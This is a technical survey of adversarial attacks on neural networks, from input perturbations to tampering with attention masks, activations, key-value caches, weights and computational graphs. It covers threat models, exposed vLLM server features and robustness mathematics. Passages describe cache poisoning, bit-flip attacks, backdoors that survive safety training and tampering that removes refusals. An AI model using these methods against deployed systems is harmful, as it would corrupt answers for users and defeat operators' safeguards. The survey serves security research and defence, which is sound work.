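# Adversarial attacks on a model's internal computation, and how they relate to adversarial inputs

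## Adversarial inputs and the parts of a model an attacker can change

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate, usually small change that makes the model give a wrong answer or one the attacker has chosen. Input-space attacks, the oldest and most studied kind, change only the input, such as some pixel values in a photograph or a few words in a film review. Internal attacks, which some papers call "structural perturbations", keep the input fixed and change something the model computes with, such as the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next or the learned weights in the model's file. Researchers designed most of the well-known defences for input-space attacks, and those defences may not work against internal attacks.

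### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They studied image classifiers, which map a picture's pixel values to one label from a fixed list. They took a correctly classified image x and searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r. Against AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the search produced pictures that people could hardly tell from the originals but the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

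Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do, even when the noise is larger, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits. This left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

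Later work mostly turned the problem round: fix a limit on the size of the change, then look for the most damaging change within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this version its standard form:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the true label and δ for the change. L is the loss, which grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The perturbation budget consists of the limit ε and how the size of δ is measured. For images, the usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, so every pixel may change at once, but none by more than ε. For example, *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour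 photographs, and 0.3 on handwritten digits.

The budget is a rough proxy for the requirement that a person would still give the original answer, which is harder to formalize. Mądry and colleagues themselves asked for better measures of visual similarity.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the success of such small changes to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a purely linear model, the score is the sum of each pixel value times a weight. If an attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with ε = 8/255 the score rises by about 96 times the average absolute weight, even though each value changes only slightly. Theorists are still studying how general the effect is. *Most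 Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that it is the normal case for convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a deep network, so attackers search for an approximate solution, mainly using the gradient. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps.

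1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every input number by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever the total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then restart from other random points and keep the worst result.

Projected gradient descent climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. The loss surface of a deep network has many separate peaks, so the result could depend on the starting point. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. Because the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, the researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. The conjecture rests on experiments, and they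 acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist, but it explains why projected gradient descent became the usual attack for testing models.

The five steps can also search for the worst change to a hidden layer, because a programmer can take the gradient of the loss with respect to any number in the computation, not only the pixels.

### Substituting words

This method is hard to apply to text because words are discrete. A gradient step from one word lands between words, and a pixel budget has no meaning. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) instead required the altered sentence to score above a threshold on an automatic measure of how close its meaning is to the original's. Their attack, TextFooler, needs no gradients, only the labels and confidence scores that the model returns for the texts it is sent.

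TextFooler first ranks the words in a text by deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the prediction changes. Then, starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and tries the rest. If any substitutes flip the label, the attack keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. If none do, it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. One negative film review in the test set described characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the classifier's label.

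The main target was BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to classification tasks by further training. On IMDB film reviews, changing 6.1% of the words cut its accuracy from 90.9% to a robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, of 13.6%. The attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns wrong, works out at 85%. Most of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to change. On a set of single-sentence reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 11.5%, but when Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random positions, accuracy was still 68.3%.

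*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the two stages but changes where the substitutes come from. It replaces each word in turn with a placeholder token and ranks the words by how much the correct label's score drops. It then takes replacement candidates from BERT's predictions for that position, which fit the surrounding sentence better than words from a synonym list. On the same IMDB task, it reduced accuracy to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words and using 454 queries per review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler. But on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler reduced accuracy further when both attacks altered the second sentence of the pair, to 4.0% compared with 7.4% for BERT-ATTACK.

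Both sets of figures overstate the models' errors somewhat, because a synonym swap can change the right answer. For example, "a kid with red hat is running" implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts, the labels agreed for 92% of the film reviews but only 85% of the SNLI pairs. An internal attack avoids this problem because it leaves the text, and therefore the correct answer, unchanged.

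### What a transformer computes

BERT and today's large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, called its embedding (512 numbers in the original model). It then adds information about each token's position and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, six in the original encoder and twelve in the common "base" version of BERT. The numbers that each layer passes to the next are its activations. These depend on the input, whereas training fixes the weights, which are the same for every input.

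Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In the attention step, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key scores how strongly the first token should draw on the second. The value is the content it draws. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and the layer then joins the heads' results. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and BERT-base has twelve.

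With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, one head computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B), output = AV

where d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over the row, so that the attention weights in A are positive and add up to 1 for every query. Each token's output is then a weighted average of the values.

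The table B is the attention mask. It has one entry for every pair of tokens, 0 where the first may draw on the second and minus infinity where it may not. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, a masked pair gets a weight of exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow to fill the gap. Masks have ordinary uses. A model that generates text must not draw on words that come later, so, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, set out, its mask has zeros on and below the diagonal and minus infinity above it. A classifier such as BERT uses the mask to ignore the padding that brings short texts to a common length. In either case the software fills in B by rule. It is neither part of the text nor something the model has learned. (The placeholder token in BERT-Attack often goes by the name "mask" too, but that is an ordinary input symbol and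 has nothing to do with B.)

Text generators have another component that matters for security, the key-value cache. They produce one token at a time. Each new token needs only its own query, but it needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The software stores those keys and values in the cache to avoid recomputing them at every step, so every later token depends on what the cache contains. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) divides the process into a prefill phase, which fills the cache from the prompt, and a decode phase, in which each step appends one more key and value.

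### A worked example

In a simple example, a single attention head classifies a short text as positive or negative. Its queries and keys are single numbers, so √d is 1. The query is 2, and the three tokens have keys of 1, 0.5 and 0 and values of +1, −1 and −1. The scores are 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output is 0.665 − 0.245 − 0.090 = +0.33, so the head classifies the text as positive.

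If an attacker now sets the mask entry for the first token to minus infinity, that token's weight drops to zero, the other two weights rise to 0.731 and 0.269, and the output becomes −1. This flips the verdict without changing the text.

The attacker has to choose the right entry, because masking the second token instead would raise the output to +0.76, and masking the third would give +0.46. Any other change that lowers the first score below about 1.31 would also turn the output negative. In a real model, one masked entry usually moves the final answer much less than in this toy example, because there are many heads (144 in BERT-base) and each layer also adds every token's incoming vector, unchanged, to the output of the attention step.

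### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can interfere with the same small computation in six places. Each row of the table starts from the unmodified example, which outputs +0.33.

| Place | Change | New output | Reach of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A synonym with key 0.6 replaces the first word; the value stays +1 | −0.06 | This text only |
| Attention mask | The first token's entry in B goes from 0 to minus infinity | −1.00 | This run of the model |
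| Activations | The first token's value falls from +1 to 0.4 | −0.07 | This run of the model |
| Key-value cache | The first token's stored key falls from 1 to 0.6 | −0.06 | Every later token that draws on the stored key |
| Weights | The weight that produces queries changes sign, so the query is −2 | −0.82 | Every text, until someone restores the weight |
| Graph | An added operation multiplies the output by −1 when a trigger word occurs | −0.33 | Every text with the trigger, even after retraining |

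The synonym and the cache edit give the same number because they change the score in the same way. But anyone who can enter text into the model can supply a synonym, while editing a stored key requires access to the running system.

Mask attacks are the most recent of the attacks that change a single run. In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) give each head of a trained model its own altered mask, applied just before the softmax. They present the method as a way to study models, not as a practical threat.

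An attack on activations usually treats the network as two parts: a lower part h that turns the input x into a hidden vector h(x), and an upper part g that turns that vector into an answer. The attacker looks for a small δ that makes g(h(x) + δ) wrong. As early as 2013, Szegedy and colleagues generated adversarial examples for the outputs of hidden layers as well as for images, and trained on them. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) perturbs the vectors of a text's first few tokens right after the embedding step. This is close to an input-space attack, but the perturbed vectors generally don't correspond to any token, so a user who can only type could not produce them.

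An attacker has far more freedom when changing activations than when changing tokens. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 16 bits of choice, while setting an activation vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each gives 8,192. The raw count exaggerates the difference, since, as Fort notes, a trained model may not use all that precision. Still, the difference makes it hard to compare a limit on changes to activations with a limit on changes to words.

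Unlike other activations, the cache persists as the model generates new tokens. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) defines an attacker who cannot change the prompt or the weights but can replace a stored key k with k + δ. The attacker can choose δ to add random noise, rotate the key without changing its length, or set the key to zero, or can find δ with a gradient search similar to projected gradient descent. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) describes an attack that edits the cache in the middle of generation and redirects what a Qwen 3 language model writes next, without changing the visible prompt.

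The weights and the computational graph are both part of the stored model. A bit-flip attack changes a few bits in the memory that holds the weights, and flipping a single bit can reverse a weight's sign, as in the table. The computational graph is the ordered list of operations that the software carries out. An architectural backdoor is hidden behaviour built into that list instead of into the learned weights, so retraining from scratch is not enough to remove it.

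### Two meanings of "exploiting the structure"

Papers on attention often say that an attack exploits the structure of the transformer. This can mean that the attacker changes the computation, as Liong and colleagues do when they rewrite the mask, or that the attacker uses knowledge of the computation to design a better input.

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) optimise a small patch in an image so that its key matches the queries of nearly all the other image regions, which draws attention away from the real content. In the three-token example, this is like replacing the third word with one whose score is 3 instead of 0. The output becomes −0.51, although the mask, the cache and the weights haven't changed. The attacker must be able to inspect the inner layers of the model, or at least of a similar one, to design the patch, but only has to supply an image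 to use it. This is an architecture-aware input attack, meaning an input-space attack that uses an internal component to guide its search.

The "latent attack" by Kumari and colleagues first computes a damaging change to a hidden layer, then searches for a change to the pixels that reproduces it. The input to the model under attack is still an altered image. BERT-Attack uses one transformer to write substitute words and treats the target as a closed box, so it doesn't exploit the target's internal structure.

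What the attacker alters at the moment of the attack determines its type, regardless of where the damage later spreads. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) describes an adversarial image whose effect persists in the cached keys and values after the image has left the conversation. When the text was kept fixed and only the cache was swapped, the attack worked only with a cache built from the adversarial image. The harm is entirely in the model's internal state, but this is an input-space attack because the attacker changed only an image. A filter that checks only the current text of the conversation would still miss it.

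## What each kind of attack assumes about the attacker

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For adversarial attacks, it also includes the perturbation budget. A success rate means little without these assumptions, because even an attack that always works poses no danger to a service if nobody outside the laboratory could carry it out.

### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

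*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards agency, defines common terms for threat models. It sorts attackers' goals by the property of the system that the attack damages. An availability breakdown keeps other users from getting timely, reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system give wrong outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks training data or details of the model. For systems that generate text or images, the report adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

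Classical adversarial examples violate integrity, while bit-flip attacks have more varied effects. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes one that severely reduces a network's overall accuracy, and *TFL* (2026) describes one that makes a language model give false answers to a few chosen prompts.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and can at most send queries and see the results. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

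Capabilities are a separate matter. For predictive models such as classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues list six:

- **Query access:** sending inputs and receiving predictions.
- **Testing data control:** altering the inputs of a deployed model.
- **Training data control:** adding or altering training examples.
- **Label limit:** a restriction on whether the attacker can also choose the labels of those examples.
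- **Model control:** changing the model's parameters, that is, its weights.
- **Source code control:** changing the code of the learning algorithm or the libraries it uses.

For generative models, the attacker's possible capabilities still include query access, training data control and model control. They also include resource control, which is the power to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it runs.

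Neither list includes the attention mask, the activations or the key-value cache. Source code control is the closest item, since someone who can rewrite the attention code can also rewrite the mask. Breaking into a server to edit its cache is an attack on the platform, which NIST leaves to ordinary cybersecurity. NIST's stages also fit bit-flip attacks poorly, because NIST places control of a predictive model's weights in the training stage, while these attacks change the weights of a model already in use.

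How much an attacker knows about a component is independent of whether they can change it. *TFL* assumes both knowledge and access: the attacker has the weights, uses gradients on a few sample prompts to find the most damaging bits, and shares a machine with the victim to flip them. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), the attacker knows only the architecture, builds other models with that architecture but different weights, and searches them offline for vulnerable bits. The attack in *Maximal Brain Damage* needs no data, and in its strictest version the attacker never runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box knowledge of it but cannot change the copy running on a company's server.

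Input-space attacks often need little knowledge of the model. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, tabulated 65 works on attacks against language models that also take images, sound or video. They counted 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box, 4 as grey-box and 9 as mixed.

### Access and budget at each place

| Place | What the attacker writes | Access needed | When | How researchers measure size | What the victim could notice |
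|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels, words or tokens | Query access, or control of a document the model reads | At each query | Largest pixel change; share of words changed | An odd image or sentence |
| Attention mask | Entries of B | Control of the code that runs the model, or a server that accepts masks | During a run | Share of entries changed | A mask that breaks the software's own rule |
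| Activations | Vectors passed between layers | Control of the running code, or a server that accepts vectors | During a run | Length of the change; number of tokens and dimensions under control | Vectors that match no token |
| Key-value cache | Stored keys or values | A compromised or badly configured server | Between generation steps or between requests | Length of the change; layers affected; how often it occurs | Text that drifts from the prompt; a cache that differs from a fresh one |
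| Weights | Bits or numbers in memory or in the model file | A shared machine, write access to the file, or a fine-tuning service | Before or during service | Number of bits flipped | Lower accuracy; a checksum that no longer matches |
| Graph | Operations in the model's program | The source code, the compiler or the model file | Usually before deployment | No common measure | Unexplained operations; wrong answers to trigger inputs |

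Most of the signs in the last column go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. A checksum of the model file, for example, misses bits that change later in memory. According to *BARE-AI* (2026), clusters of flipped bits can also get past simple error-correcting codes, the spare bits that memory chips use to repair faults. *BARE-AI* proposes monitoring the model for any departure from its expected behaviour. This should catch an attack that ruins accuracy, but it is less likely to catch one like *TFL*, which is designed to leave the answers to unrelated prompts correct.

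### Why "small" changes meaning

A limit on how much an attack can change an image's pixels is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. People don't look at attention masks, so a limit on changes to a mask can't serve the same purpose.

Liong and colleagues allow their mask attack, HackAttend, to block 1% of the entries in each attention matrix it alters. For a text of 15 tokens, that is 2 of 225 entries. They measure the change by Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ. A low distance means that the attacker has to cut few connections, but they take it as a sign that the new mask is similar to the old one.

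Each altered mask entry removes a connection completely, so the mask budget limits only the number of changes, whereas a pixel budget limits the size of each one. The 1% limit applies to each matrix separately. Another setting limits the layers and heads that HackAttend may target. Its highest value allows all 144 heads of BERT-base, though the attack need not alter them all at once.

The percentage of mask entries an attacker alters hardly matters to a defender. Software fills in the mask by rule, so a program can recompute it and compare the result with the mask in use, which reveals even a single altered entry.

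Attacks on the cache have no common measure of strength. Hossain and colleagues vary the strength of random noise, the share of keys set to zero (from 0.5% to 5%) and the angle by which they rotate a key (from 15° to 45°), and these quantities can't be converted into one another. Rotating a key by 45° leaves its length unchanged, but the difference between the old key and the new one is 77% of that length. For attacks on activations, Fort counts how many tokens' vectors the attacker controls and what fraction of each vector's dimensions.

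For attacks on weights, a change counts as small if it is feasible and hard to trace. Hardware attacks can exploit only a few bit flips, and fewer flips are harder for the victim to find. *Maximal Brain Damage* counts an attack as stealthy if the victim cannot identify the source, even if they see accuracy fall and suspect tampering. *TFL* typically needs fewer than 50 flips, and its definition of stealth also includes limiting the damage to other answers.

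Attack limits of 1% of mask entries and 8/255 per pixel have no common scale, so comparing success rates under them does not show whether a model is more fragile internally or at its input.

### How the interface moves the boundary

The input is whatever a system accepts from outside, so the same change can be an internal attack on one system and an input-space attack on another. A graph neural network, a model for data such as social networks or molecules, takes a list of nodes and the edges between them. The edges determine which nodes can exchange information, much as a transformer's attention mask determines which tokens can attend to which others. But the edges are part of the input, and on a social network anyone can add one by following another user.

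Language models that take in more than plain text raise the same problem. Fort points to two designs in which outside material enters as vectors rather than as tokens. Some retrieval systems, which look up passages relevant to a question, encode those passages and join the resulting vectors to the prompt's activations. Some image-reading models insert vectors computed from a picture between those of the words. Fort concludes that an attacker might control activations directly. Someone who runs the retrieval pipeline could do this, but someone who only supplies a picture or a web page can reach only the vectors that the encoder produces for some picture or text.

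Some servers let callers skip the encoder and send vectors directly. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, the open-source serving program vLLM accepts vectors mixed with text in any chat message if the operator enables this. The developers advise operators to enable it only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. They don't mention the risk that well-formed vectors may steer the model. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* recommends the feature when an image encoder or a retrieval pipeline has already produced the vectors. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, the feature works in NVIDIA's serving package with vLLM but not with two other engines, TRT-LLM and SGLang. An attacker could therefore carry out an attack on embedding vectors like Fort's through an ordinary request if the server accepts vectors, but would otherwise have to break into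 the server.

Whether a caller can submit an attention mask depends on how detailed the mask is. Hugging Face's popular Transformers library used to prevent users from supplying full token-by-token masks. *4D masks support in Transformers* describes an option for passing in a custom one, but this helps programmers who run the model, not people who send text to a server. In vLLM, custom mask functions are part of the server's own attention code.

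Some servers accept a simpler mask from the caller. In AWS's *Triton on SageMaker*, the client program prepares an attention mask along with the tokens for a BERT model, and Modular's *Deploy with Triton* lists the mask among the inputs of a similar server. That mask has only two dimensions, one for the texts in a batch and one for the tokens in each text. A caller could use it to hide a whole token from every head, which would flip the verdict in the three-token example, but not to cut a single connection in a single head. HackAttend needs a separate table for each layer and head, so it requires control of the model's code.

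A careless operator can expose other components. According to vLLM's *Security*, the server's API key does not protect the network address used to update the model's weights. *Security* recommends putting a filter in front of the server to pass only approved kinds of request. When several machines share the work, they exchange cached keys and values over connections that are insecure by default, so the operator has to isolate that network. vLLM also loads compiled graphs from a folder without checking their integrity, so anyone who can write to the folder may be able to change what the server runs.

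Attackers can also reach a cache through ordinary queries when a server reuses cached entries for other requests. Traditionally, a server does this only when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens. To save more work, some newer systems reuse a passage's entries wherever it recurs, even though its keys and values also depend on the text before it. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this by putting an optimised prefix before a common, harmless passage and letting the server cache the result. When a victim later submits the same passage, the server supplies the contaminated entries, although the victim's input doesn't contain the attacker's prefix.

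*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. The system discards the poisoned steps, but the cached entries of later, harmless-looking steps still carry their influence. vLLM's developers describe a simpler failure. Callers can label an image with an identifier, and if two callers use the same identifier for different images, the server ignores the later image and uses the cached result of the earlier one.

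HijackKV and the reasoning attack are still input-space attacks, like the adversarial image whose effect persists in the cache. A filter on the victim's own input will miss them too.

### Intrusion, diagnosis and stress testing

Researchers use internal attacks to study real break-ins, to learn how a model works, and to test it under harsher conditions than it will face in deployment.

A claim about intrusion needs a plausible way for the attacker to reach the component. Hossain and colleagues name compromised software and misconfigured shared servers as routes to the cache. In their experiments, they wrote the changes into the cache themselves, so the results show what a break-in could do but not how likely one is. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the route is much clearer for models whose weights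 are public, leaked or open to fine-tuning by customers. Someone who has downloaded a copy of a model can tamper with it without breaking in, for instance to remove its refusals of harmful requests.

HackAttend's stated purpose is diagnosis, which doesn't require an attacker to have any way of reaching the model's internals. Such work should be judged by whether the connections it cuts reveal what the model relies on. Che and colleagues also use tampering as a stress test, much as engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect. The stress test is informative about a closed model only if the success of internal attacks helps predict the success of input attacks.

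### Why not simply replace the output?

An attacker who can edit a model's computation could, it seems, simply replace its output, and so would not need a carefully chosen mask to make a classifier print "positive". vLLM's developers reason similarly about security. vLLM can spread its work over a cluster of machines managed by a program called Ray, and anyone with access to such a cluster can already run any code on it. The developers therefore do not regard hiding passwords from some of the machines as a meaningful barrier on its own.

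The objection is decisive against HackAttend as a practical attack, because anyone who can insert a new mask into every layer just before the softmax can also change the final scores. It is nearly as strong against an attacker who has taken over the whole server but only makes small changes to cached keys. But many attackers have less control. The attacker in *TFL* shares a machine with the victim but doesn't control the victim's program. This attacker can flip some stored bits using Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. Researchers have demonstrated such flips on real hardware. A caller who is allowed to submit vectors can't overwrite the server's reply either, and neither can the attacker in *HijackKV*.

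Some attackers also have access only once, so they can't keep replacing outputs. A supplier can instead ship a model with a backdoor, which doesn't require continued access to the system. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.

Replacing outputs is also easier to discover than tampering with the model, because it takes extra code that an administrator may find. Flipping bits in memory leaves the program and the model file on disk unchanged. An attacker who replaced outputs would also have to supply a believable answer to every question, whereas a tampered model writes its own. For example, the attack in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* overwrites a stretch of the cache with one computed in advance for another topic, and the model then writes the rest.

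In a stress test, the "attacker" is an evaluator who wants information about the model and would learn nothing by replacing its output. A version of the objection still applies. If an evaluator adjusts a model's activations until it gives the right answer to one biology question, the adjustment may have supplied the answer, and the evaluator learns nothing about what knowledge the model contains. Che and colleagues call this answer-forcing and cite Fort's attack as an example. To avoid it, they optimise each change to work for any prompt. One change can hardly supply the answers to many different questions, so correct answers are much better evidence that the knowledge was already in the model.

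## How input changes and internal changes are related mathematically

Limits on input changes and limits on internal changes have no common scale in general, but for a particular model, one can be partly converted into the other. If the model's upper layers withstand every internal change of a certain size, the whole model withstands input changes of a related size. But a model that withstands input changes may still be vulnerable to internal changes.

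### Which internal states an input can reach

As before, f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the lower part of the model and g is the upper part. An attacker who adds d to the input changes the hidden vector from h(x) to h(x + d). An attacker with access to the hidden layer could leave x alone and get the same result by adding h(x + d) − h(x) to the hidden vector. An internal attacker with no limit on the size of the change can therefore do anything at that layer that an input-space attacker can.

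Some internal changes match no input change, because h maps inputs to only some of the possible hidden vectors. For example, if images have 3,072 pixel values and the layer has 10,000 activations, the hidden vectors that images can produce lie on a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions in a 10,000-dimensional space. Text is more restricted. There are finitely many texts up to a given maximum length, so they can produce only a finite set of separate points.

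Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the activations of every token, for instance to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered hidden vector of one and the ordinary hidden vector of the other is a function of the model's weights. If the network uses smooth activation functions, this function is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero, so a model with random starting weights almost surely has no match for that pair of prompts. Because there are countably many pairs, it almost surely has no match for any of them. Ordinary training preserves this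 property. An attacker can choose a steering vector that makes one prompt's hidden vector match another's at one token, but the two sequences almost surely differ at the next token.

On three small open models, the researchers also tried to turn steered activations back into prompts. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the given activation. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they chose the closest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

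The theorem covers only exact matches, so a prompt might come close enough to the steered activations to have the same effect. It also assumes unlimited numerical precision, although the experiments gave the same result on a model that used 4-bit numbers. A prompt can also produce similar behaviour through a different internal state. When Mishra and colleagues put 32 or 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

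### What a robust upper part guarantees

To convert one budget into the other, an analyst needs a bound on how much h stretches a change. Suppose that for every input x′ within ε of x,

|h(x′) − h(x)| ≤ L_h · |x′ − x|

The number L_h is a Lipschitz constant of h near x. Suppose also that g gives the same answer for every hidden vector within L_h · ε of h(x). Then f gives the same answer for every input within ε of x, because an input change of size at most ε moves the hidden vector by at most L_h · ε, and g's answer is constant over that region. For example, if L_h = 5 and no hidden change of size up to 0.5 alters g's answer, then no input change of size up to 0.1 alters f's answer.

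A model with a two-number hidden layer shows why the converse fails. Let the input be a single number x, and let h(x) = (x, 0), so that L_h = 1. Let g(a, b) output "positive" when a + 10b is above zero. At x = 1, the model withstands any input change smaller than 1. But if an internal attacker moves the second hidden number from 0 to −0.11, a + 10b becomes 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, and the output flips. No input produces that hidden vector, so testing with altered inputs would not find the weakness.

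The converse can fail even when every hidden vector can be produced by some input. Suppose h multiplies one input number by 10 and another by 0.1, so L_h is 10. A hidden change of 10ε in the second direction is within the converted budget, but producing it would require changing the input by 100ε.

Kumari and colleagues found this gap in real image classifiers. To keep the internal attacks from being much larger, they set each hidden layer's budget in proportion to the average change that adversarial images caused there. Classifiers trained to withstand altered images were still less accurate under attacks on hidden layers than under attacks on pixels. The training had lowered the whole network's Lipschitz constant, estimated near the test images, but had no consistent effect on the constants of the upper parts. This finding led them to latent adversarial training, which applies worst-case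 changes to a hidden layer during training.

The guarantee is often weak in practice because tight values of L_h are hard to compute. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) describes the standard bound for fully connected and convolutional networks, which is the product of the largest stretch of each layer. Twelve layers that each stretch a vector by at most a factor of 2 give a bound of 4,096. The true constant may be far smaller, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction the most, but computing it exactly is NP-hard and therefore infeasible for large networks.

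*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses the one-way result to derive a safe radius around an input. The derivation starts from the flatness of the loss, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights of the layer after the last hidden vector change slightly. Flatness gives a radius around the hidden vector within which the loss stays nearly constant, and the Lipschitz constant of the lower layers converts this into a radius around the input. The guarantee holds only near the point where flatness was measured.

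Gradient attacks often move an image from one flat region into another, where the model is confidently wrong. Walter and colleagues' formula for sharpness, the opposite of flatness, explains why the model can be wrong in a flat region. One of its factors is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the probability the model gives each class. With two classes, that factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure, whether or not it is right. Flatness at a single point is therefore poor evidence that an answer is correct.

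### Trading an input change for a weight change

Flatness concerns weights and adversarial examples concern inputs, and what joins them is an identity from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, then for any matrix A

W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)x

On the left the input has changed, and on the right the weights have. To imitate the addition of d to x, choose A = d xᵀ/|x|². Since xᵀx = |x|², this gives Ax = d. The required weight change is

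ΔW = W d xᵀ / |x|²

and (W + ΔW)x = W(x + d). If W is the first layer, every later layer receives the same numbers in both cases, so the two attacks have exactly the same effect on x.

They differ on every other input. For another input x′, the altered layer adds

ΔW x′ = W d · (x · x′)/|x|²

This is the original shift, Wd, scaled by how far x′ extends in the direction of x. An input at right angles to x is unaffected, and one equal to half of x gets half the shift. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the dot product of two images is never negative, and it is zero only if no pixel is above zero in both images. A weight change designed for one photograph will therefore shift the output for nearly every other photograph in the same direction, by varying amounts.

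In a language model, the spillover is limited to texts that contain the altered token. The first layer looks up each token's embedding, which is equivalent to multiplying W by a vector with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The vectors for two different tokens have a dot product of zero, so changing one token's embedding leaves the others unchanged. An input-space attacker who replaces "totally" with "fully" in a film review changes one text. The equivalent weight attack overwrites the embedding of "totally" with that of "fully", which affects every text containing "totally".

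An attacker can reduce the spillover, but this generally takes a larger weight change. Replacing xᵀ/|x|² in the formula with any uᵀ for which u · x = 1 doesn't change the effect on x. If u is also at right angles to a set of other inputs, the weight change has no effect on the outputs for those inputs. Such a u exists unless x is a weighted sum of the others. It is at least as long as x/|x|², and much longer if x is close to such a sum, and the size of the weight change is proportional to its length.

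Even on a single example, weight changes can also produce outputs that input changes can't. If Wx has more dimensions than x, changing x can't produce every output vector, but adding a suitable ΔW to W can produce any output vector from any nonzero x.

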